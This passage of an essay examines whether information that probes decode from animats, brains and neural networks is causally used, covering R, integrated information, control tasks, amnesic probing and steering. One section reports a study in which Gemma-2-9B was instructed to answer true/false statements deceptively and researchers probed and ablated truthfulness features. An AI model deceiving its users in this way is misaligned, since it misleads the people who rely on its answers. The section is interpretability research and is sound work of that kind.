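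An experimenter can predict what such an animat will do without a classifier, but may not understand its strategy even after learning all the rules. Marstaller and colleagues wrote eight equations that exactly describe the network's behaviour in one flawless agent from a similar experiment with larger brains, yet they still call designs like this "epistemically opaque". They developed R, their measure of representation, partly to find out what such networks carry information about.

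### Information beyond the sensors

The measure is

R = H(E:M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S, M),

where E is the state of the environment, M is the state of the hidden elements and motors, and S is the state of the sensors (not the brain state, as in earlier formulas). R is the mutual information between the environment and the internal states once the sensor readings are known.

Marstaller and colleagues' digital camera would score very highly without this condition, but its R is zero because the stored copy of the scene adds nothing to what is on the sensor. Suppose instead that both of an animat's sensors are off and the block is equally likely to be moving left or right. If a hidden element is on when the block moves right and off when it moves left, it removes the one bit of uncertainty that the sensors leave, so R is 1 bit.

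For E, Marstaller and colleagues used their four yes-or-no features of the environment. The current sensor readings completely determine one of these, whether any sensor is active, so it can add to R only if it describes an earlier moment. They also calculated R for earlier states of the environment. R was higher for one step ago than for the present, and higher still for two steps ago, but lower for three. They take this as evidence of memory. An agent needs at least two steps to judge a block's direction and must act soon afterwards.

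The four features leave out finer details, such as the block's exact distance, so R may underestimate how much information an agent's brain carries about its world. Albantakis notes that even agents with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits, and infers that the task requires little categorical information beyond the sensor readings. But that figure covers only the categories the experimenters chose.

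Marstaller and colleagues ran 200 evolutions of 10,000 generations with each of two kinds of network. One used logic gates, like the animats' brains, and the other used weighted sums, like most artificial neural networks. Average R rose over evolution in both, but it rose further in the logic networks. The logic networks reached perfect performance in 18 runs, while the best weighted-sum network made 77 of 80 decisions correctly. At the end of evolution, logic networks with higher R tended to perform better (rank correlation 0.55). The correlation for weighted-sum networks was −0.10, not reliably different from zero.

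Marstaller and colleagues suspect that memories form less easily in weighted-sum networks. Another possible reason is that they reduced each hidden unit's continuous value to on or off before calculating R, and this reduction can discard information. They argue that it does not bias R, but their argument is exact only for very fine subdivisions, and two values per unit is the coarsest subdivision possible.

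They also found that, as the logic networks evolved, their movements became less predictable from the sensor readings one step earlier. This suggests that the agents increasingly relied on memory, but it doesn't show which remembered features affected their movements.

### An element connected to nothing

Albantakis objects that R doesn't show whether the information it measures has any causal role. Suppose an experimenter adds an element to an animat's brain that copies the hidden element for direction and has no outputs. The copy has the same R as the original, apart from the one-step delay in copying. A classifier trained on the copy could decode the direction about as well, but the animat would move exactly as it did before.

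Both methods also start with categories that an observer has selected. Albantakis concludes that the resulting information is meaningful to the investigator, and that whether it is causally relevant to the animat is a separate question. She adds that an objective way to choose the categories wouldn't solve the problem, because R and decoding would still only measure correlations.

Her essay describes the classifier method but reports no decoding experiment, so it isn't evidence that evolved animats carry much decodable information that they don't use. Her argument is about what R and decoding can establish in principle, and the unconnected copy is enough to support it.

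Researchers know every connection in these simulated agents, so they can look for real cases of elements the agent doesn't use. Albantakis and colleagues mark hidden elements with inputs but no outputs as having no causal role. Marstaller and colleagues describe a test in which they force each element on or off and see whether the agent's performance changes. If it doesn't, they count the element as inert, though the test could miss a working element that has a backup.

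### The causes and effects of one gate

Albantakis proposes measuring how an element constrains what came before it and what comes after. If an element M is in state m, its *cause information* and *effect information* are

ci = D(p(past | m), p(past))

ei = D(p(future | m), p(future)),

where "past" and "future" are the states of the whole system one step earlier and one step later, and D is a distance between two probability distributions. The distance in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out the theory behind these measures, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a probability p between two states that differ in k elements costs p × k.

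Suppose a hidden element is an AND gate with the two sensors as its inputs, so it turns on only if both sensors were on one step earlier. Before we know the gate's state, the four sensor states 00, 01, 10 and 11 each have probability ¼. If the gate is on, the sensors must have been at 11. Moving all the probability there contributes ¼ × 2 from 00 and ¼ × 1 from each of 01 and 10, so the cause information is 1. If the gate is off, only 11 is ruled out. Its probability of ¼ is divided equally among the other three states, so the cause information is 1/12 × (1 + 1 + 2) = ⅓.

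Suppose the gate's only output goes to a motor that copies it. If the gate's state is unknown, the motor is equally likely to be on or off at the next step. Knowing the gate's state makes the motor's next state certain, which moves a probability of ½ from one motor state to the other. The two states differ by one element, so the effect information is ½. Cutting the connection to the motor reduces the effect information to zero.

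| State of the gate | Cause information | Effect information, output connected | Effect information, output cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Off | ⅓ | ½ | 0 |

An observer can learn just as much from the gate after its output is cut. When the gate is on, a large block must just have been overhead, so a classifier can still identify the block as large. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* therefore takes the smaller of the cause and effect information as the information an element has for the system itself. This value is zero for the gate without an output. It would also be zero for unit b in the two-unit model, even though that unit distinguishes faces from houses with 90% accuracy.

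The calculation treats every past state as equally likely, however often it occurs while the animat is catching blocks. *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory* describes this as applying Bayes' rule with a uniform prior. It amounts to setting the sensors to every possible state rather than observing which ones occur, so regularities in the world can't be mistaken for effects of the wiring. But it also gives situations the animat may never encounter the same weight as common ones.

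Positive effect information isn't enough to show use either, because the gate might change another hidden element that never influences a motor. To connect an element with what the animat does, an experimenter has to follow its effects over several steps, or start from a movement and work backwards.

### Tracing a movement back through the brain

Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, searched for the causes of each motor state among the states of the sensors and hidden elements one step earlier. An earlier state can be a cause only if the motor state raises the probability that the earlier state occurred. The strength of the cause is roughly the logarithm of the factor by which that probability rises.

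In one example, an animat moved right, which required its left motor to be off and its right motor to be on. The states of one sensor and one hidden element caused the left motor to be off, with a causal strength of 1.415 bits. The states of the same sensor and two other hidden elements caused the right motor to be on, with a strength of 0.415 bits. The other sensor was connected to both motors but was not part of either cause. It did contribute when the animat moved right again 17 steps later. Even a complete wiring diagram therefore doesn't show which elements cause a particular movement.

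The researchers then traced the causes of those causes back for up to 15 steps, or until only sensors were left. They compared animats from three conditions, each with 50 populations that evolved for 30,000 generations. One group did the standard task, another did it with only one sensor, and a third had to catch blocks of sizes 1 and 4 and avoid sizes 2 and 3. The causal chains were longer in the two harder conditions. In the successful one-sensor animats, hidden elements also made up a larger share of the causes than in the standard task, as expected if memory made up for the missing sensor.

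This method identifies which elements caused a movement, but not what those elements indicate about the block. It also depends on a particular definition of causation. Juel and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions exist, and that it is still disputed whether the causes of a cause also count as causes of its effect.

An experimenter doesn't have to settle that dispute to test whether an animat uses a block's direction. If a classifier can decode the direction from a hidden element, she can reverse the element's state while a block is falling and rerun the rest of the trial. If the animat then moves as it would for a block going the other way, that is strong evidence that it uses the element's information about direction.

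### Whether meaning requires integration

Albantakis claims that decodable information may have no causal role. This claim requires no special theory. She separately claims that information can be meaningful for a system itself only if the system is integrated.

The second claim comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Its central quantity, Φ, measures how much a system's structure of causes and effects changes when the connections in one direction between two parts are cut, using the cut that makes the least difference. A network whose signals only run forward has no backward connections, so a cut in that direction changes nothing and Φ is zero.

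Seven of the 13 flawless animats had a Φ of zero. Their hidden elements could store information by feeding back to themselves, but did not influence one another in both directions. In the other six, hidden elements did feed back to one another, and Φ was above zero. Albantakis describes a brain with zero Φ as "a cascade of switches" whose only boundary is one that an observer draws. In her view, the brains with Φ above zero contain a small entity with its own causal borders.

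She argues that no part of a system can know what its inputs mean. A neuron that fires whenever a person sees a picture of Jennifer Aniston receives only electrical signals from other neurons, and none of those signals contains the meaning "Jennifer Aniston". So she thinks that meaning must come from what the system *is* as a whole, and that only an integrated system is a whole in this sense.

I don't think the animats give us much reason to accept the integration requirement. As *What Does 'Information' Mean in Integrated Information Theory?* explains, the theory starts from five claims about consciousness that it treats as self-evident, then states what physical systems must be like to satisfy them. The integration requirement comes from the claim that each experience is unified. Someone who doubts these claims, or doubts that they apply to meaning in general, can reject the requirement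 and still accept that a system may not use the information that can be decoded from it.

The seven animats without integration performed as well as the six with it. If an element in one of them stores a block's direction and steers the motors accordingly, the animat uses that information in the ordinary causal sense, whatever its value of Φ. Albantakis accepts that a purely feedforward network could in principle solve any task, given enough elements and time steps.

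Harder tasks favoured integration. When the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, all eight runs that scored above 90% produced integrated brains. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, attribute the advantage of such brains to fitting more mechanisms into the same number of elements and connections, which matters a lot when a brain has at most four hidden elements. This advantage explains why evolution might favour feedback, but it doesn't explain why information would need feedback to be meaningful.

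Even when a brain is integrated, an observer still has to relate its internal states to the world, which was the complaint about R and classifiers. The brain's cause-effect structure concerns its own past and future states, not the blocks. In the best animat from the hardest task, Albantakis and colleagues interpreted the joint state of two hidden elements as "keep going right", but only from an outside perspective.

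### Damaged agents that are easier to predict

Larger agents can't be analysed as completely, but researchers can still damage their networks and compare the effects on behaviour and decoding. Hayes (2026) did this in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, using agents that searched a 7 × 7 grid for three resources while avoiding three threats. Each agent had 40 steps, limited and noisy information about its surroundings, and a store of energy that could run out. Some had recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and others had spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do.

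Hayes trained probes on the networks' early activity to predict whether the agent would later collect everything safely and efficiently. He scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The highest score was 0.802, for a spiking network. The recurrent network performed best overall on the harder versions of the task, but its probe had the lowest score of the five trained networks, 0.715.

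A probe easily decoded whether energy was low, scoring about 0.93 even without the variables that explicitly tracked energy. Yet replacing the agents' energy reading with a neutral value lowered their success rate by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The agents may have made little use of the reading, although other parts of the network could have compensated. The reading was also one of their inputs and fully revealed whether energy was low, so under a measure like R the agents would not count as representing low energy.

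Other kinds of damage lowered the success rate far more. Removing the spiking units' ability to hold their charge between steps lowered it by 44.7 points, and erasing the agents' running record of recent observations lowered it by 31.3. But erasing the record did not lower both success and early decoding in any of the five networks. Across all 55 combinations of network and damage, both fell in only 13. Hayes warns that such sudden damage may put a network into states that never occurred in training, so the results show what the trained networks depend on, not what they would need if they were retrained.

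Hayes also suggests that damage could make an agent *more* predictable if it began to fail in the same way every time, though he gives no figures. Suppose a healthy agent succeeds on 70% of trials and its failures depend mostly on chance events near the end, so a probe trained on its early activity predicts them poorly. If damage left the agent able to reach only resources next to its starting position, it might succeed on 10% of trials, and a probe could predict almost perfectly which ones.

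## Information that artificial networks carry without using it

A network with billions of parameters has too many states to examine one by one, unlike an eight-element animat. But a researcher can read the exact activity of every unit, without scanner noise or voxels that combine the activity of thousands of cells, and can run each extra trial in moments. If a classifier decodes information that the network doesn't use, poor measurement probably doesn't explain the mismatch.

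### Training a probe on one layer

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the fourth layer of a language network carries the part of speech of each word. She feeds in several thousand sentences in which linguists have marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each word, the layer produces a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, which she saves with the word's label. She then trains and tests a classifier on these lists, as she would with brain recordings. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. She can do this for every layer, and she doesn't need to average over repeated runs, because the same sentence normally produces the same numbers.

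Alain and Bengio, who worked on computer vision, were one of the groups that introduced probes in 2016. They compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

The usual argument for linear classifiers is stronger here than in fMRI, where no neuron takes voxels as its inputs. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, later parts of the network take weighted sums of the same numbers the probe reads. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, use this to explain why linear probes succeed so often. If a later part reads a feature by computing w·h, where h is the layer's activity, only the component of h along w can affect the result.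 The feature therefore has to lie along the same direction in every sentence, where a linear probe can find it.

The argument runs from reading to decodability, so it doesn't rescue the decoder's dictum.

Linear probes can miss information that a network uses. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output stage with a nonlinear one. In one run, the network got about 95% of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same states got about 20%.

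### How much the probe learns for itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may owe more to the probe's learning than to anything the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang measure this with a *control task*. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 parts of speech, so that "cat" might count as an adverb in every sentence. The network can't have worked out these tags, because the researchers invented them. A probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

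selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In a control task, "cat" has the same tag in every sentence, and most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe with enough capacity can be very accurate. Shuffling the labels, as in a permutation test, would give "cat" different tags in different sentences, so the probe would have nothing to learn and its accuracy would fall to chance.

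Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language network from 2018. These are the results for its first layer.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the large nonlinear one predicts meaningless tags almost as well. Most of its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech could therefore come from memorising which words are usually nouns and which are verbs.

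Selectivity can also differ widely between two networks with nearly the same probe accuracy. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version of the network whose layers had never been trained. Those accuracies alone would suggest that training added almost nothing, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe must have relied on other information there.

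Pimentel and colleagues criticize control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointing out that a lookup table with no learned parameters would solve the control task for every word it had already seen. The control task also differs from the real task in more than its randomness, because real words can be ambiguous ("run" can be a noun or a verb) while each word's control tag is fixed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the network's weights were random. The control score therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, and low selectivity may mean only that the network makes words easy to identify.

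*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property. Even if so, high selectivity is evidence only that the information is available, not that the network uses it.

### Networks that had no need of the property

A more direct way to look for unused information is to train a network on a task where that information can't help. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) did this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using networks that read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. From a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, the researchers kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so a network trained on these pairs couldn't improve its answers by telling past from present. For comparison, they trained another network on the same number of pairs drawn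 from the whole collection.

They then trained probes on both networks to distinguish past from present, using separate sentences in which the tense varied. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and again with pairs whose objects were all singular. The results below are for a design that averages the network's states over all the words in a sentence. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

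| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Ravichander and colleagues tested four network designs on three properties, and the two accuracies were within three points of each other in all twelve comparisons. Someone who saw only the 82.8% figure might conclude that the network used tense to compare sentences, although tense had never helped it do so.

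Most of this information was already in the networks' word embeddings before training began. Each embedding is a list of numbers for a word, which another program had learned from a large amount of text. When the researchers started with random embeddings instead and trained on the full collection, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, and whether tense had varied during training again made little difference.

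The selection of past-tense pairs wasn't perfect. The researchers identified tense with a parser and simple rules, which agreed with the labels in a standard probing dataset about 89% of the time, and the tense of other verbs in the sentences could still vary. An artificial task avoided both problems. A network took two strings of letters and classified whether they began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers randomly chose half of the strings and inserted a *c* at a random later position in each, so its presence had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still identify which strings contained a *c* considerably more often than chance.

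These experiments show that the property was useless for the task, but not that the networks didn't use it. A network trained only on past-tense verbs might change its answer when given a present-tense one, because nothing in its training taught it to ignore tense. To find out, a researcher would have to change the tense information and see whether the answers changed.

### Right answers behind wrong ones

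Tense was irrelevant to those networks, but a network can also fail to use information that it needs. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied "procedural hallucinations", in which the prompt determines the right answer but the model gives a different one. In one task, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", continues with 256 tokens of filler (a token is a word or part of a word), sets KEY2 to "banana", adds another 256 tokens of filler and asks for KEY1. The researchers also placed twelve copies of the competing word throughout the filler.

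Qwen2.5-3B, a small openly available language model, answered only 20% of 800 trials correctly. In about 64% of its errors, it gave another of the roughly 50 possible answers. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on half of all the trials to identify the right word from the model's last layer at the point where the answer was due. There must have been about 200 of these wrong-word errors in the other half, and the probe identified the right word in 73.9% of them, compared with about 2% expected from guessing.

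The probe scored much lower in other conditions. Halfway up the network, it was right on only 8.3% of these errors. With twice as much filler, accuracy at the last layer was 39.0%. In a harder task, where the prompt gave one key three values in turn and asked for the first, accuracy was 35.4% with the shorter filler and 12.4% with the longer.

The last layer therefore carried information about the right word that the model's choice didn't reflect. Karim and colleagues define *routing efficiency* as the ratio of used to available information, where the used information is the mutual information between the right word and the model's choice. They estimate the used information from the model's accuracy through Fano's inequality. This gives only a minimum, which can't show that the used information is small, so the pattern of errors is more persuasive than the estimate.

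Their definition of use is also strict, because it counts only the highest-scoring word. The model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary as a weighted sum of the last layer's activity. The vocabulary has far more words than the layer has units, so almost any difference in that activity changes some of the scores. Information about "apple" probably did raise the score for "apple", but not enough to make it the highest, so it would be more accurate to say the information had too little influence than that it had none. In a similar run of the same task, the right word scored 1.81 below the best wrong candidate on average, which makes the wrong word about six times as likely.

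The probe also had an advantage over the model, because it was trained on several hundred examples labelled with the right answers. In the researchers' template, the question is always about KEY1, so the right answer is always the first word in brackets. A probe could succeed by finding the trace of whichever word came first, even if nothing in the model connected that word with the question. A simple check would be to change only the question, from KEY1 to KEY2. If the probe still output "apple", it had been decoding word order.

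The evidence partly supports the researchers' view that the model computes the right answer and then fails to output it. A probe of the first layer's state at the answer position scored 1.9%, so that state contained almost no trace of the right word, and the model must have brought the word forward from hundreds of tokens back. But it presumably brought the wrong word forward too, since it output that word, and having both available doesn't mean it had selected one.

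The model could handle the question itself. With 1,024 tokens of filler, it got none of 400 trials right, but it got 399 right when the prompt repeated the correct pairing every 128 tokens. Other models may not have this problem at these lengths. Gemma-2-2B, which is about the same size, was right on 99.5% of trials with the shorter filler.

### The ostrich with three legs

Networks that take both pictures and text can fail in a similar way when a picture contradicts what is usually true. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, showed models pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs, and asked how many legs the animal had. The smaller of two Qwen models they tested answered correctly for 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 it got right, it gave the same answer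 after the edit.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate nonlinear probe for every layer to predict the correct count. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the familiar count for an edited picture, a probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above one half. The figure was 62.5% for the larger model. Both figures include only layers where the probes were over 90% accurate on held-out pictures. In later layers, the probes increasingly favoured the familiar count.

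Counting a case if any of several layers passes gives the probes many chances, and nonlinear probes can do some of the computation themselves. The researchers therefore also compared how far each edit moved the probe toward the new count with how far it moved the model's own output. In the smaller model, the relationship was weak in layers 12 to 23 (slope 0.12) and strong in the last twelve layers (slope 0.88). Information in the middle layers was decodable but only weakly related to how much the answer shifted. Similarly, replacing the state from an ordinary picture with the state from its edited version had little effect before the late layers.

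Even at the end of the network, the edit multiplied the odds of the true count over the familiar one by only about 1.35 on average. As with "apple", the information reached the output but was too weak to change the answer.

Whether a probe finds information also depends on the form in which the researcher looks for it. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a multiple-choice task about which of two objects is closer. In computer-generated scenes, probes at the point where the model prepares its answer could barely identify the closer object, but they were better at predicting the letter of the correct option. A researcher who tried only the first kind of probe might have thought the information was missing.

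### Why training leaves unused information in place

Some unused information is simply left over from the input. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to what is already there:

r₍ₗ₊₁₎ = r₍ₗ₎ + Δ₍ₗ₎,

where r₍ₗ₎ is the activity passed into layer l and Δ₍ₗ₎ is what that layer adds. To remove something, a layer has to add its opposite. If no layer does, the information stays. ELMo's untrained layers also preserved enough about the words for a probe to label their parts of speech, although they had never learned anything.

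Networks also carry some unused information because it comes with information they need. To compare two sentences, a network has to distinguish many words, and a probe can then decode tense from the difference between "walked" and "walks". Ravichander and colleagues note that a successful probe shows only that the network encodes something correlated with the property, not what that something is.

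Training also puts little pressure on a network to remove this unused information. It changes each weight according to how a small change in that weight would affect the network's errors, so it doesn't push the network to erase information that has no effect on them. Limited space may provide some pressure. When Ravichander and colleagues shrank the network in the letter task, its accuracy stayed about the same, but the probe became worse at detecting the irrelevant *c*.

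A network may also carry information that it doesn't use on one trial because other trials require it. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025), models received a picture and a caption that disagreed and were instructed to report one of them. Probes could decode both, whichever one the instruction named. Keeping both is useful for a model that may have to report either, at least until it has processed the instruction.

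Language models are trained to predict the next token, but they also compute features that don't help predict it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace these features to two causes. The first is *pre-caching*, in which the model learns to compute a feature at one position because it can use that feature at later positions. The second is *circuit sharing*. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at some positions, the model may also compute it where it isn't.

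One experiment used sequences whose first half was random and whose second half repeated the most frequent token from the first. During the first half, a probe could decode which token was most frequent so far, even though that information couldn't help predict the next token. The researchers then retrained the network so that errors at later positions couldn't shape earlier states, and gave the two halves separate weights. The probe's performance during the first half was lowest when both changes were made.

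The network may well use a pre-cached feature at a later position, so a researcher who checks only the next token cannot conclude that the feature is unused. A feature that is present only because of circuit sharing may have no effect anywhere.

Rofin and colleagues also studied a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes can decode the board from the network's states, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, the researchers found no reliable influence from training on the immediate next move, but pre-caching and circuit sharing had both contributed. A piece on such a square may affect which moves are legal several turns later, so whether the network uses the information depends on which move the researcher asks about.

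## Removing or changing decoded information in artificial networks

A researcher can test whether a network uses information such as tense by changing only the part of the activity that a probe reads, then letting the network finish its computation on the same input.

### Projection and steering

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of possible activity patterns. Let v be that direction, scaled to length 1, and let h be the layer's activity. To remove whatever the probe reads, the researcher computes the *projection*

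h′ = h − (h·v)v.

In the earlier two-voxel example, faces produced an average pattern of (3, 1) and houses (1, 3), and the classifier's weights were (2, −2). Suppose the two voxels are instead two units in a network. Scaling the weights to length 1 gives v = (0.71, −0.71). For the face pattern, h·v is 1.41, so the part of the pattern along v is (1, −1), and subtracting it leaves (2, 2). For the house pattern, the part along v is (−1, 1), and subtracting it also leaves (2, 2), so the probe can no longer distinguish the two patterns.

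The projection's effect on the network depends on how later units combine the two activities. A later unit that subtracts the second activity from the first got 2 for faces and −2 for houses before the projection, and gets 0 for both after it. A later unit that adds the two activities gets 4 with or without the projection.

The other intervention is *steering*, which moves the activity along the probe's direction:

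h′ = h + λv,

where λ sets the size of the move. With λ = 2.83, steering adds (2, −2) to the house pattern and turns it into the face pattern. If the network uses the difference between the patterns, it should now treat the house as a face.

Any change to a network's activity might disturb its output, so researchers repeat the intervention with random directions as a control. For steering, they can move the activity the same distance along a random direction. Projection is harder to match because, in a layer with thousands of units, little of the activity usually lies along any one random direction, so removing it changes almost nothing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter control in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, scaling up each random change until it was as large as the real one.

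### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made an early systematic comparison of how well a probe decodes a property and how much removing that property affects the model's predictions. They studied six linguistic properties in the language model BERT. They edited the activity of its last layer to remove each property, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the word was visible in the input, so BERT was right 94% of the time before the edits.

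A single projection rarely removes a property completely, because other directions may also encode it. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, projected out its directions, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the latest probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
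|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is available but unused. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the last one.

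They also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (rank correlation 0.085). This is weak evidence, because with only six properties the measured correlation could easily be near zero even if the true relationship were fairly strong. Probe accuracies for different properties also aren't directly comparable, because always giving the most common label would score 86% for named entities but 11% for grammatical relations.

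The drop also grows with the number of directions removed, without exception. The layer has only 768 units, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind. For grammatical relations, the random control did nearly as much damage as the real removal.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three, so the method gave no evidence that BERT used those two. They then tried a method that needs only one direction per class, the average pattern for that class minus the average pattern for all the other classes.

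With this method, removing grammatical relations meant removing 41 directions, which lowered word accuracy from 94% to 79%. Removing 41 random directions left it at 94%. Accuracy fell to 65% when detailed parts of speech were removed and to 87% when coarse ones were. LEACE, a method designed to remove all linearly decodable information while changing little else, produced smaller drops, to 87% for grammatical relations, 71% for detailed parts of speech and 90% for coarse ones. BERT seems to use all three properties to predict words, but removing grammatical relations lowers accuracy by only about 7 to 15 points, and most of the original 87-point drop came from destroying other information.

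### Removing more than the property

Even a precise method may remove information that is only correlated with the property. Suppose a network sorts pictures by colour, and most of the red objects in the probe's training data are round. A probe trained to detect roundness may put some weight on units that carry colour. Projecting out the probe's direction would then make the network worse at sorting, even though the network never used shape.

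Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the correct labels for the removed property and retraining the final step. If only that property was missing, accuracy should recover. Accuracy did recover for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. But recovery doesn't prove that the removal was precise. In the example, the network had lost colour and had never needed shape, but telling it which objects are round would still help it guess which are red, so its sorting would partly recover.

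Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) go further and call probing classifiers "unreliable for concept removal and detection". The more precise methods address part of this criticism because they do much less damage to the rest of the activity, but they can't separate two properties that nearly always occur together in the training data.

### A truthfulness probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which parts of a probe's direction affected a model's behaviour. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, factual statements about topics such as cities and chemical elements, and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

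The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an activity pattern as a sum of a few features from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and again by how much a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

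Removing features that were high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that were high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model kept giving valid answers, so the flips were not a sign that it had broken down. The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, with removal of the shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and removal of the probe-only features flipping 8.5%.

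Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so the model does use information along that direction, although the paper's title might suggest otherwise. The attempt to find the important features from the probe's weights alone failed. A feature can align closely with the probe and still contribute little because it is seldom active. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account, the 16 features they selected flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction.

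Large weights in a brain decoder don't reliably show where the information is, and the large weights in this probe didn't reliably show what affected the answer either.

Most of the flipped answers went from "True" to "False". In one run with 800 statements, 86 answers flipped this way and only 4 went the other way. Removing the features took away some of the model's evidence for "True" rather than making the model more honest, which is roughly what one would expect if the model used them as a sign that a statement was true.

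### Decodable at every layer

Zhang and colleagues found a mismatch between layers in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both pictures and text. They gave it text-only questions. Some described a walk and asked whether it ended where it started, and others asked whether a logical expression was true. A probe could tell the two kinds of question apart perfectly at all 32 layers. This accuracy is less impressive because the two kinds use different words, such as "left" and "forward" in one and "and" and "or" in the other.

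They computed the direction to remove from the model's input vectors rather than taking it from the probe. It was the direction between the average vector for words and the average vector for pieces of pictures. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the walks by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on the logical expressions by 5.6. Removing it at layer 20 had almost no effect on the walks. A probe that could read only this direction was also perfect at layer 5, but it did nearly as well throughout the first half of the network, so its accuracy would not have singled out layer 5 as the one that mattered.

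When Zhang and colleagues removed the direction from the first eight layers together, performance fell about 15 points more on the walks than on the logical expressions. None of 20 random changes of equal size produced a gap nearly that large.

It is harder to say what the model lost. The questions about walks have yes-or-no answers, and in related runs the model was right only 41% to 47% of the time before any intervention, so a drop of 27.6 points puts it far below chance. A model that had merely lost track of the walk should have guessed. This one must have reversed many of its answers or stopped giving valid ones, so the removal may have affected how it responds as well as what it knows about the route. Zhang and colleagues think a general problem with answer formats is unlikely, because the same kind of removal hardly changed scores on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics in several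 of their models.

They also found the opposite mismatch. In Qwen3-VL-8B, another model for pictures and text, removing one direction had a much larger effect than removing any of 100 random ones. Yet a probe that read only this direction told the two kinds of question apart just 54% of the time, compared with an average of 83% for random directions, so a search for the most decodable direction would have missed it.

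### Board states in Othello

Some interventions do show that a network uses what a probe decodes. One of the best-known cases is an Othello network, similar to the one Rofin and colleagues studied, that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that a nonlinear probe could decode the positions of the pieces from the network's activity, while linear probes did poorly.

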